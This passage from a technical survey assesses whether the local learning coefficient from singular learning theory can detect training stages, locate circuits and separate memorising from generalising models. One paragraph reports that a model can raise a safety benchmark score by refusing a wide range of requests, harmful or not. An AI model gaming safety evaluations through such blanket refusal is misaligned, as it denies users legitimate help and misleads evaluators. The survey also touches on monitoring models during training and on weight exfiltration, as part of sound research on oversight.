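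The free energy formula also gives a reason for some stages to occur. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which SGD approached a general solution before a memorised one. Their regression model had 2.65 million parameters. They drew the weights for each series from a fixed set of tasks instead of generating new ones. A model can learn ridge regression, a standard method that works for any weights, or it can memorise the tasks and work out which best fits the series so far. Memorising gives a lower loss on those tasks but fails on new ones.

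With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. With only a few tasks, they went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, they learned ridge regression and did not move away from it.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. As the number of tasks grows, the memorising solution should become more complex, so its LLC should rise, while its advantage in loss over ridge regression should shrink. Estimates on the finished models agreed with this, as the LLC of the memorising models overtook that of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the detour began to appear.

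Two results fit the theory less well. The LLC of the memorising models stopped rising with the number of tasks beyond 32, possibly because the models had not memorised the tasks completely. The theory implies that memorisation should always replace ridge regression eventually, but with 362 or more tasks it never did. The models may have needed more training or more capacity, or SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here.

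The experiment is better evidence for SLT as an explanation than for the LLC as a detector, because Carroll and colleagues report the LLC only for fully trained models. They found the detour by testing the models on new tasks and by using principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the models' outputs varied.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move between two basins, which are regions of low loss around different solutions. The network moves from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a generalising basin with a lower LLC.

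Cullen and colleagues trained a network of about 163,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 53, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples climbed, while accuracy on the training examples hardly changed. They estimated the LLC from the training examples alone, so it tracked an improvement that they could otherwise have seen only with held-out examples.

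Their theory supports the account less than the measured curve does. They derive formulas for the LLC of both solutions. For the network in this experiment, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, which reverses the proposed order. But the two figures are not really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second, while the generalising formula assumes that every hidden neuron makes a distinct contribution.

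The theory also doesn't predict when grokking will happen. In Watanabe's formula, one solution overtakes another as the dataset grows, but in grokking the dataset stays the same. Given enough data, a Bayesian learner choosing between two solutions that fit equally well would prefer the one with the lower LLC from the start. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the timing as a separate question about how SGD moves. Lakkapragada tried to predict the timing from free energy, as described above, but found only a weak relation.

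The LLC can fall during a good change or a bad one. In grokking, it fell as the network got better at new examples, and in the regression model Hoogland's team studied, it fell as the model got worse at unusual ones. Someone monitoring the LLC could tell that the model was changing, but would need other tests to tell whether the change was good.

### Would simpler measures do as well?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that such experiments did not show the LLC to be useful, because one can find out when a small transformer acquires an ability by testing for it at each checkpoint. He also thought the changes in the language model were so large that basically any test for big changes would reveal them.

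Studies of larger models support him. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs (bigrams), and then those of longer and longer sequences. Simple word counts were enough to reveal this progression, which is similar to the small language model's move from bigrams to longer sequences.

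*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) locates a major transition in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The evidence is a grammar test, on which accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 per cent, and a comparison of the model's activations (its internal signals) at different checkpoints. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure from fractal geometry to divide the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters into three stages that are not visible in the steadily improving loss. Comparing activations is probably the most serious alternative to the LLC, because it also requires no guess about what the model is learning.

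The work Greenblatt was criticising contains further support for his criticism. The regression model's stages lined up closely with changes in how widely its attention heads spread their attention, a measure that is easy to compute.

Murfet replied that the theory had led him to a less obvious prediction. In mid-2023 he had predicted from the free energy formula that the loss would stay nearly constant in some stages while the LLC fell, and he counted one such stage in the language model and two in the regression model. One might afterwards link such a stage to, say, the size of the normalisation weights, but he saw no reason why anyone would have picked that measure in advance from the thousands available. He accepted that a more general measure might also register the change, such as the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, or the trace of the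 Fisher information matrix. But he said this did not seem to be true of the regression model's fourth stage.

The published figures support part of his reply. The regression model's third and fourth stages fit the prediction well, since together they account for less than 5 per cent of the total fall in loss, while the LLC fell by a third of its earlier rise. The language model's third stage fits badly, because the loss fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, about twice as fast per step as in the next stage, and the LLC fell by only 1.57.

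The prediction was also loose. Hoogland's team note that a lower LLC at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but they say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem. As with grokking, an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start.

The paper agrees with Murfet about curvature. The team computed the trace and the largest values of the Hessian for the regression model, and these revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 120,000, the curvature rose while the LLC kept falling. But this rise began close to the boundary at step 126,000, so a curvature plot would at least have drawn attention to that point in training. The paper reports no such comparison for the language model, and no test of the Fisher trace for either model.

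Cullen and colleagues made the same comparison during grokking. The Hessian trace followed the LLC closely, peaking before the network generalised and then falling, so it would have detected the transition just as well. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. The researchers interpret this later stage as the network simplifying internally without changing its answers, so it is unclear what an overseer would gain from detecting it.

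Greenblatt's objection therefore holds for most of the stages found so far. Murfet's best example is the late training of the regression model, where both the loss and the curvature were poor indicators of the change. A test on unusually large inputs would have exposed even that change, but the LLC has the advantage that nobody has to think of the right test first. To measure this advantage, researchers could compare the LLC with activation similarity on the same checkpoints and count the changes that only the LLC reveals.

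### From small models to production runs

All the models in these three LLC studies had fewer than 4 million parameters. No developer appears to have published an LLC stage analysis of a production-scale training run, though a company could have done one privately. The compression study described earlier estimated the LLC for Pythia checkpoints with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but for a different purpose.

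Computing time is one obstacle. Hoogland's team needed about 200 hours on one graphics processor to estimate the LLC across the language model's checkpoints, but only about 6 hours to train the model. For the repeat runs, they used fewer sampling chains and different chips, which cut the measurement to about 2 hours per run, compared with 1.5 hours for training. Developers could save more time by measuring fewer checkpoints, but they might then miss short stages such as the language model's third.

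The stages of a large model also might not stand out. The team expects only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC. They suspect that even the plateau after the bigram stage is prominent partly because their vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, since each pair of tokens is much rarer in a larger vocabulary.

A developer who wants to intervene during training also needs to know about a transition in time to act. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have mostly matched LLC turning points to known events after training had ended, and nobody has yet predicted a transition before it occurred. Even detecting one promptly would be difficult with the present method, which identifies a peak or trough from the checkpoints on both sides. The survey also warns that a sharp change in overall performance can be the sum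 of many attention heads developing gradually, so a boundary in the whole model's curve may not show which parts are responsible. Murfet and his colleagues have responded by measuring the LLC of single components, or on one kind of data.

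## Does it show when and where a circuit forms?

A single LLC for a whole network doesn't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced two refinements in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. One measures the LLC of a single component, such as an attention head, while every other parameter keeps its trained value. The other measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the training data. Using either or both gives a refined LLC, which helped the team find a new circuit in a small transformer. In two tests from 2026, on a much larger model and on a toy network, the link between the geometry of the loss landscape and the circuits was weaker.

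### Measuring one component

Suppose all parameters are fixed at their trained values except those of one component, v. Some nearby settings of v keep the loss on the chosen data within ε of its present value. The volume of those settings shrinks like ε^λ, as before, and λ is the refined LLC. The only changes to the sampler are that it applies noise and gradient steps to v alone and draws its batches from the chosen data.

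The refined LLCs of the parts don't always add up to the LLC of the whole. For the earlier loss (u+v)², fixing either parameter at zero leaves the square of the other, so each has a refined LLC of 1/2. These add up to 1, but the LLC of the whole is only 1/2. The two parameters affect the loss only through their sum, so measuring them separately counts the same effect twice.

The opposite happens for u²v². At the centre of the cross, fixing one parameter at zero makes the loss zero whatever the other's value, so both refined LLCs are 0, although the LLC for both parameters together is 1/2. Ji and colleagues give an example of how this could arise in a network. Two components have strengths a and b, both trained to 1, and together produce the output a + b − ab. The output stays at 1 if either component is removed, but falls to 0 if both are removed. Each component is a backup for the other,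 so measuring them one at a time makes both look irrelevant.

Changing the data brings back a problem with the estimator, which assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss. A network trained on a mixture of text is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss for code alone.

### How the heads of a small transformer diverged

Wang and colleagues studied the same training run of the two-layer language model as Hoogland's team. Each layer has eight attention heads. Wang's team first worked out what each head did without using the LLC. They replaced a head's output with its average, a method called mean ablation, and looked at which predictions worsened most. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The other eleven mostly predicted multigrams, which are common sequences of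 tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

The refined LLCs of the heads followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. A clustering program sorted the curves into groups that largely matched the types the team had found by ablation. The match is encouraging, but there were only eight curves per layer, and the team chose the number of groups by eye because the standard measures of cluster quality did not help settle it. The groups also mostly fitted the heads of three more models that the team trained from different random seeds, with some errors, such as a previous-token head that was placed in the current-token group.

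In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher refined LLCs, while the induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower ones. This fits with the LLC measuring complexity, because an induction head applies one rule to any text, while a multigram head stores many separate sequences.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLCs on general text, but one had a much higher value on code from GitHub. The team predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablating it supported the prediction, since the model's performance suffered most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The refined LLC on code also suggested that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other one. The team confirmed the order by removing each head in turn and measuring how well the model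 still learned in context.

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler measures on this model. The trace of the Hessian revealed the boundaries between the first and second stages and between the third and fourth, but not between the second and third. For single heads, it partly separated the types, though its curves were noisier. Ablation distinguished heads about as well as the refined LLC and usually needs less computing time. One form of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different input, ranked the trained heads in nearly the same order as the LLC did. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told Filan that he thought a number of other techniques could also sort the heads. The strongest argument for the refined LLC is therefore a discovery that the other methods had not suggested.

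### The multigram circuit

A single attention head can learn a simple multigram, but a longer or nested one may need heads in both layers to work together. The team expected any such cooperation to begin in the third stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They also suspected that it would displace some of the simple multigrams the heads had already learned.

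To look for this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data. The loss then measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the one-layer model's. A head's refined LLC on this data should therefore reflect how much the head contributes to predicting the kind of multigrams that one layer can handle.

Early in training, these values were similar to the ones for ordinary text. From about the third stage they were lower, and they began to drop in the first-layer multigram heads while still rising in the second layer. This surprised the team, because ablations had indicated that the first-layer heads were mainly predicting multigrams throughout training. The drop suggested that these heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to supporting heads in the second layer.

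In one of several tests of this idea, Wang and colleagues compared individual multigrams at the end of the third stage and at the end of training, and found that some had moved from one head to another. For example, a first-layer head initially handled phrases such as "years ago", but a second-layer head later handled them. Another first-layer head at first completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", and by the end was involved in closing brackets and quotation marks.

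The strongest evidence comes from path patching, which disrupts the signal from one component to another while leaving the first component's other effects intact. The researchers disrupted the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to the second-layer head that matches brackets. On sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss starting around the point in training where the refined LLC had suggested a change of role. On sentences without nesting, it raised the loss somewhat in the fourth stage but little by the end of training. A calculation from the weights also showed that the second-layer multigram heads drew more on the output of the first-layer ones during the fourth stage.

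The researchers named this cooperation the multigram circuit, and believe it is the first nested-bracket circuit found in a transformer trained on natural language. Hoogland told Filan that the team still relied on ablations to verify the circuit and did not fully understand the model. He described the falling LLC as the kind of observation that "can set you off" on an investigation.

The researchers already suspected that the heads would begin to cooperate, and they knew roughly when, so they chose the one-layer model as a reference. They found the right heads using the refined LLC, but a researcher without that hypothesis might not have made the measurement.

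### A known circuit in a larger model

Testing whether the geometry is reliable requires a circuit that researchers have established by other means. Ji and colleagues built such a test in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, at all 154 of its public checkpoints. The model has 144 components across 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position in the text separately.

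The task was to close nested brackets of four types. An exact solution keeps a list of the brackets still open (a stack) and closes the most recent one first. Pythia-1B learns the task gradually and incompletely. At the last checkpoint, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket in 59.5 per cent of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

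Using only interventions, the researchers identified 26 components that carry out the task in five steps: encoding the current bracket, updating the stack, looking up which type needs closing, converting that type into a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. To check this, they removed the directions that represent the stack from the outputs of the components responsible for it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, but stayed at about 60 per cent when they instead removed the same number of random directions.

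They then compared this circuit with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. For one parameter, a small change δ shifts the predictions by about ½Fδ², where F is the Fisher information and the shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With many parameters, F is a matrix whose eigenvalues give the sensitivity in each independent direction, and the Fisher trace is their sum.

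The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures in the earlier formula for a bowl-shaped loss, so that formula connects the matrix to the LLC estimate. If nβ is small compared with γ, the estimate is proportional to the trace, so steep directions dominate it. If nβ is large, each direction that is steep enough adds about 1/2, so the estimate is about half the number of such directions. Ji and colleagues call this the large-temperature count, although a large nβ means a low temperature in physics.

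The difference can change which of two components looks more constrained. Suppose one component has a single direction with curvature 100, and another has ten directions with curvature 1. With γ at 1 and nβ at 0.001, their estimates are 0.045 and 0.005, so the first looks more constrained. With nβ at 1,000, the estimates are 0.5 and 5.0, so the second looks more constrained.

### Changes in geometry and changes in effect

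Ji and colleagues measured the geometry and the causal effect for every component at every checkpoint. The causal effect is how much the predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. They then tested whether the two measures changed together from one checkpoint to the next. The table gives median partial rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and control for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

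| Measure of a component | All 144 components | The 26 in the circuit | The other 118 | Paired with the typical component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling its output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The first row's result is weaker than it looks because, as the last column shows, a component's Fisher trace followed the typical causal effect across the model almost exactly as well as it followed the component's own. The components' Fisher traces mostly rose and fell together, so a change in one reveals little about that component in particular. There was some individual signal, since 82 per cent of components matched their own effect better than they typically matched other components' effects.

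The count is more specific to each component, but it failed where it would be most useful, because it barely tracked the growing effect of components already in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how many directions matter from how much they matter. Suppose a component has one parameter, trained to 1, and multiplies it by a fixed strength s to set the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher information is s². Setting the parameter to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 50 when s is 10. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases because only one direction matters. A component's effect can therefore grow a hundredfold without changing its LLC.

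The measure in the last row was by far the best predictor of the causal effect. It records how much slightly scaling a component's output up or down changes the model's predictions. This scaling is close to a mild form of ablation, so the high correlation with ablation's effect is not surprising. Once the researchers controlled for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to the causal effect.

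The number of effective parameters in a component also depends on the chosen cutoff, because nothing in the model separated the directions that mattered from those that didn't. As the researchers raised the inverse temperature, the count included additional weakly constrained directions, and it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase over much of the range they examined.

### Whose change is it?

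Even a real change in a component's geometry may be caused by changes elsewhere in the network. To measure this, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the later layers from different checkpoints. Only about a fifth of the change in the Fisher trace came from the component's own weights. About 35 per cent came from earlier parts of the network, which determine the component's input, and 44 per cent from the rest, mostly later layers, which determine how its output is used. When the Fisher trace rose late in training, the component's own weights had the net effect of lowering it.

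A refined LLC has the same difficulty, because estimating it fixes the other parameters at each checkpoint, but they still change between checkpoints. So a rise in a head's refined LLC may mean that the head has learned something, or that a later layer has begun to rely on it. Both could be part of a circuit forming, but the change is in the head in the first case and in the later layer in the second.

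Backup components are also a problem in Pythia-1B, where the eight heads in the first layer act as a group. At step 32,000, removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80 on the researchers' scale, while the effects of removing them one by one added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). The LLC estimate for all eight heads together was slightly lower than the sum of their separate estimates, which is a sign of overlap, but a researcher would have to think of measuring them as a group to find it.

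The results for the finished model are better, at least on artificial strings, where an LLC estimate ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. That comparison used only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers hadn't identified the circuit on natural text, so the components may have had different functions there. The 0.64 is also weaker support for the LLC than it seems, because the estimate ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997). Both correlations also depended on how the researchers scaled the parameters. When they applied the same amount of noise to every weight, instead of noise in proportion to typical weight size, the correlation rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

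These results come from one model, Pythia-1B, and one artificial task. The model learned the task gradually, using different attention heads as training progressed, which makes this a hard case for a method designed to detect distinct changes.

### Beyond curvature

SLT is meant to capture structure that curvature misses, as in the earlier example of w⁴. To see how much of it there was, Ji and colleagues separated the part of the loss that curvature explains, which has the shape of a parabola, from the rest. When they moved a component's parameters a distance r in random directions, and averaged over each direction and its opposite, the loss rose by about

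A · r² + B · r⁴

where A is half the Fisher trace and B is the first correction beyond curvature. The correction matters more for larger moves. For the loss w² + w⁴, it adds 1 per cent to the parabola at w = 0.1 and doubles it at w = 1.

The researchers first kept the parameters within a region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, the correction was typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate at a fairly high inverse temperature. It became large only when they let the parameters move further, and it then followed a trend common to the whole model rather than a component's role in the circuit. In this model, the LLC estimate provided almost no information about the circuit beyond the Fisher information.

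SGLD goes well outside the region where predictions are preserved. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise from 160 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.04 for every parameter. In Pythia-1B, this moved the weights by about three times their typical size. The researchers ran 48 chains at each of four combinations of standard settings, and none ended inside the region. At the smaller step size, the sampler's slight downhill drift also trained the model on the test strings, so the loss fell below its starting value and most of the LLC estimates were negative.

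The outcome was worse with the weaker localisation used to survey all the checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 on average, close to the 10.83 that guessing at random from its whole vocabulary would give. An LLC estimate from such draws describes a network that has lost nearly all its ability to do the task.

A stronger pull towards the trained parameters doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the draws inside the region took a localisation strength of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings, and at that strength the loss barely affected where the draws went. These runs used plain SGLD, and the adaptive samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend might do better. The result doesn't overturn the findings on the small transformer, where ablations confirmed the main conclusions. But anyone applying the refined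 LLC to a larger model should first check what the sampler does to the model's predictions.

Oddly, the estimates from these distant draws rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket (correlation 0.46), a development that the local measures missed. The correlation between changes in the estimates and changes in this ability from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the two shared a long-term trend, but the estimates did not usefully indicate when the ability changed.

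### Movement without a transition

In a 2026 forum post, a researcher described a smaller and less formal test of whether the LLC gives no signal when no circuit is forming. The test used a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to represent several features in only two dimensions. In superposition, features share dimensions instead of having one each. The expected event is a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions it uses, from about 1.81 to 2.

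In runs with a clean jump in rank, the local learning coefficient (LLC) was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But only about a quarter of 20 runs that differed only in random seed had a clean jump. The features had also emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the higher LLC coincided with the later jump in rank rather than with their emergence.

Changing the sparsity of the features, meaning how often they were absent from the input, produced the more damaging result. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features, one for each dimension, and had no superposition and no transition. The LLC still drifted about three times as much during training as it did at the usual sparsity of 0.7. The researcher concluded that the LLC is useful for confirming a change that other measures have found, but too unreliable to track circuits on its own.

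The post deserves less weight than the Pythia-1B study because the network is tiny and a jump in rank is not a circuit in the usual sense. The comparison between sparsities is also questionable, since changing the sparsity changes the data and the scale of the loss, and Lau and colleagues advise against comparing estimates across different contexts. A network that learns to keep two features has still learned something, so its LLC should move. The test does refute the simplest version of the claim, that a moving LLC is by itself a sign of a circuit forming. The low share of clean jumps is also a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from a single training run.

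### From a signal to a circuit

By itself, a refined LLC can show that a component has become more or less constrained on some kind of data, compared with its own past or with similar components. This can be a useful clue, as it was for the multigram circuit. But researchers need interventions to learn what the component computes, whether its own weights are responsible for the change, and whether another component would take over if it failed.

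Researchers can also use interventions to follow circuits through training without SLT. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) did this for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. But with this approach, researchers have to choose a task first and then find its circuit. If the refined LLC could show which components to examine, and when, it would save them much of that work and might lead them to circuits they had not thought to look for.

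Nobody has yet shown this in a large model. Ji and colleagues found their circuit first and then looked for it in the geometry. In a more convincing test, researchers would identify the components and the time of the change from LLC curves alone, and only then run the ablations. They could also change the training data to make a circuit grow or delay it, and check whether the geometry changes as predicted.

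## Can it tell apart models that perform equally well?

Developers and evaluators usually compare finished models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. Two models can earn the same score for different reasons. One may have memorised the answers during training, while the other learned to solve the problems. Safety tests have the same weakness. Renascence's *AI safety benchmarks flawed, UK security institute finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a model can raise its safety score just by refusing a wide range of requests, harmful or not.

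The LLC might separate such models because a network that memorises has to store every answer, which constrains many parameters, while a general rule may need only a few. The LLC describes the particular solution a network has reached. Older measures of complexity, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, can't detect the difference because, as Lau and colleagues point out, they describe everything an architecture could learn and so are the same for two networks of one design.

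A lower LLC would mean a simpler solution in the LLC's narrow sense, but the simpler solution may be less safe. For example, refusing every request that mentions a weapon is probably simpler than judging what the user intends, so a model that does this would get the lower LLC if the LLC reflected that difference. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of which solutions are possible before concluding much from a difference in LLC.

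### Image classifiers with the same training loss

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They varied three settings of SGD, one at a time: the size of each training step (the learning rate), the number of examples per step (the batch size), and how much each step continues in the direction of earlier ones (the momentum). In most runs the training loss fell to zero, so the finished networks could not be told apart by their loss.

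The LLC estimates did distinguish them. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and higher accuracy on new pictures. The effects of learning rate and batch size held with and without momentum. Penalising large weights, a common way to discourage overfitting, also lowered the LLC.

These networks performed equally well only on their training pictures. Accuracy on new pictures also separated them, and it takes much less computation to measure. The experiment is still encouraging because it suggests that the LLC could help when researchers have no suitable new examples. It is less clear that degeneracy explains the result. Researchers have long associated large learning rates and small batches with flatter minima, and the estimator only partly counts directions in which the loss rises slowly, so flatness alone could lower the estimate. Measuring the curvature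 of the same networks would help settle this.

### A rule and a lookup table

Modular addition offers a clearer contrast between memorising and generalising. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by p, so with p = 23 the answer to 15 + 12 is 4. A network can learn this rule or memorise a table of answers. Panickssery and Vaintrob studied both cases at a hackathon in October 2023, and reported the results in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. (This is the same Vaintrob who disputes SLT's explanation of such measurements.)

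They first trained networks that generalised, for prime values of p up to 53, and averaged the estimates over five runs. The estimates rose almost linearly with p, at about 8p. The theoretical value for the simplest solution is 4p, and they had expected their estimates to be off by more than a factor of ten. They define the coefficient as an effective number of parameters, which is twice the λ used here, but this does not affect comparisons between their networks.

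They then trained the same kind of network on a table of random answers, in which swapping the two inputs leaves the answer unchanged. These answers follow no other rule, so the network has to memorise them. The estimates were now about 0.8p² plus a constant. Since the networks trained on 80 per cent of the p² entries, each memorised entry added about one to the estimate. At p = 25, 0.8p² is 500, while 8p is 200.

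Network size mattered much less. The largest networks had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but their estimates were only slightly higher. One would hope to see this in a measure of what a network has learned.

The comparison has two main limits. First, Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted their results for both kinds of network only between p = 23 and p = 25. For larger tables, the memorising networks had too few parameters to store everything, and their estimates stayed higher but followed the square of p less closely. Second, the two kinds of network learned different tasks, so anyone could tell them apart by testing them on an entry outside the training data. Two networks with the same task and the same score, one of which had memorised its answers, would match the evaluator's problem more closely.

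In the same project, the networks at p = 53 contained between four and seven separate circuits for addition, but their LLC estimates were within about 10 per cent of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob count this in favour of SLT, because a count of curved directions would give either zero or a number that grows with the number of circuits. The earlier loss u²v² shows how the theory can account for the result. The LLC is the same at the centre of the cross as on either arm, so an additional way to reach zero loss does not raise it. For an evaluator, however, this means that two models can have the same LLC but different internal workings.

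### Compression in larger models

The main evidence from larger models is the compression study of Pythia by Urdshals and colleagues. They give an informal argument for why the LLC should predict how precisely a computer has to store the parameters. Rounding d parameters to a grid with spacing h can move them anywhere within a small cell, whose volume is about h^d. The loss should stay within a tolerance ε if this cell is no larger than the region of low loss, whose volume is about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives

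bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For a fixed model size and tolerance, the number of bits should therefore rise in proportion to the LLC.

To test this, the researchers took checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, restricted each parameter to a set of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), though they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

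Other forms of compression were less closely related to the LLC. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the results for the largest model levelled off late in training. When they removed whole attention heads, the results were too erratic to compare with the LLC.

The close fit is less impressive because both quantities rose steadily during training in most of the models. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted compressibility against the training step, so any measure that grows steadily during training might have fitted about as well. The checkpoints also differed in loss, so the study does not show whether the LLC can separate models that perform equally well. One could test this by training two models differently to the same loss and checking whether the one with the higher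 LLC is harder to compress.

Another problem is that the estimates were only in the hundreds, for models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For an LLC of 500, a billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per parameter, which is absurdly low. The formula leaves out constants and applies only to small tolerances, so nobody should expect an exact match. But the researchers themselves list unrealistic values among the problems of LLC estimation, and they compare values only within one model, using the same sampler settings.

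### Singular psychometrics

One project aimed to bring the LLC into official evaluations. Researchers already apply psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits through tests, to AI models, using only the models' answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, analyses 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and estimates each model's traits and each question's difficulty. But a method based only on answers can't distinguish between two models that give identical answers.

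In its review of 2024, Timaeus announced that it was working with AISI on "singular psychometrics", which would consider how a model achieves its score as well as the score itself. In an early 2025 update on Manifund, a funding platform, Timaeus said the aim was to find out whether the LLC could distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that "truly generalizes" on it. Timaeus had not raised all the money it requested in its proposal, and had gone straight to this project, the last on its list. It said the work was on track to finish by the end of March 2025 and promised a final update in April.

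As of December 2026, neither Timaeus nor AISI appears to have published an answer. The most closely related public material is a software repository, *Analysis Tools for Singular Psychometrics*, which the Australian research institute Gradient Institute produced with Timaeus. Its citation instructions list a 2025 paper, *Psychometrics for Pythia*, by Liam Carroll and six colleagues, but give no journal or link, and there seems to be no public copy. The repository probably belongs to the same project, but this is not certain because it doesn't mention AISI.

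The software analyses how Pythia models' losses on individual tokens change during training, and looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the changes. It also fits curves relating loss to the LLC across models of different sizes. An evaluator could use such a curve to see what LLC to expect at a given loss, and a model far from the curve might have reached that loss in an unusual way. But the repository contains tools and sample data, and no results on whether the LLC can detect a memorised benchmark.

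A second project with AISI did lead to a paper. It examined how far a model can be compressed in theory, and what that implies for weight exfiltration, the theft of a model's parameters. A thief has less data to move if the model compresses well. The Pythia study matches this description. AISI funded it, and Edmund Lau, by then at the institute, was one of its two lead authors. The study leaves the security question mostly to future work, but suggests that the theory could eventually set a lower limit on the number of bits needed to transmit a particular capability.

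### What a usable test would need

An evaluator would first need to try the method on models whose training is known. They could train one copy of a model on the benchmark's answers and another on similar problems until both had the same score. If the LLC on the benchmark questions differed consistently across many such pairs, the method would have passed its first real test.

The same experiment should include alternatives that need less compute. Rewording the questions may be enough to expose a model that memorised them. Evaluators should also compute the Fisher information, since Ji and colleagues point out that only comparing it with the LLC can show whether the LLC adds anything.

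A threshold would be harder to set, because the LLC depends on the task. Among the modular addition networks that generalised, the LLC estimate rose by about 240 between p = 23 and p = 53 because the task got bigger. Which solution has the lower LLC can also change. In the regression experiment by Carroll and colleagues, it was the memorising solution when there were few tasks and the generalising solution when there were many. An evaluator would need a separate threshold for each benchmark, and would have to check how often it wrongly flagged a model that had learned to solve the problems.

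Comparing models with different architectures is probably the hardest requirement. In theory, the LLC stays the same under any smooth and reversible change in how a network's parameters are expressed, so superficial differences should not matter. In practice, such changes can still affect the estimates, which depend on the steepness of the loss and the sampler's settings. Even within the Pythia family, Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.000003 for the largest.

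Two features of Ji and colleagues' method would make comparisons fairer. The method scales each random change to the typical size of the weights it affects, so that larger weights alone don't make a network look more robust or more fragile. It also measures how far the changed network's predictions depart from the original ones, instead of how well the changed network predicts the data. The trained network is then exactly at a minimum of this measure, which removes the bias from training that stopped early. Neither feature has yet made values from two different architectures comparable.

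Evaluators would also need access to a model's weights, because the sampler works by changing them. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, at least for models of moderate size. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about three and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor. Timaeus reports that a few hundred draws often give consistent results even for large models, although those results can still all be biased in the same way. Given these constraints, the most realistic early use would be to compare versions of one model that a developer has fine-tuned in different ways, using the same sampler settings for each.

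## Can it trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

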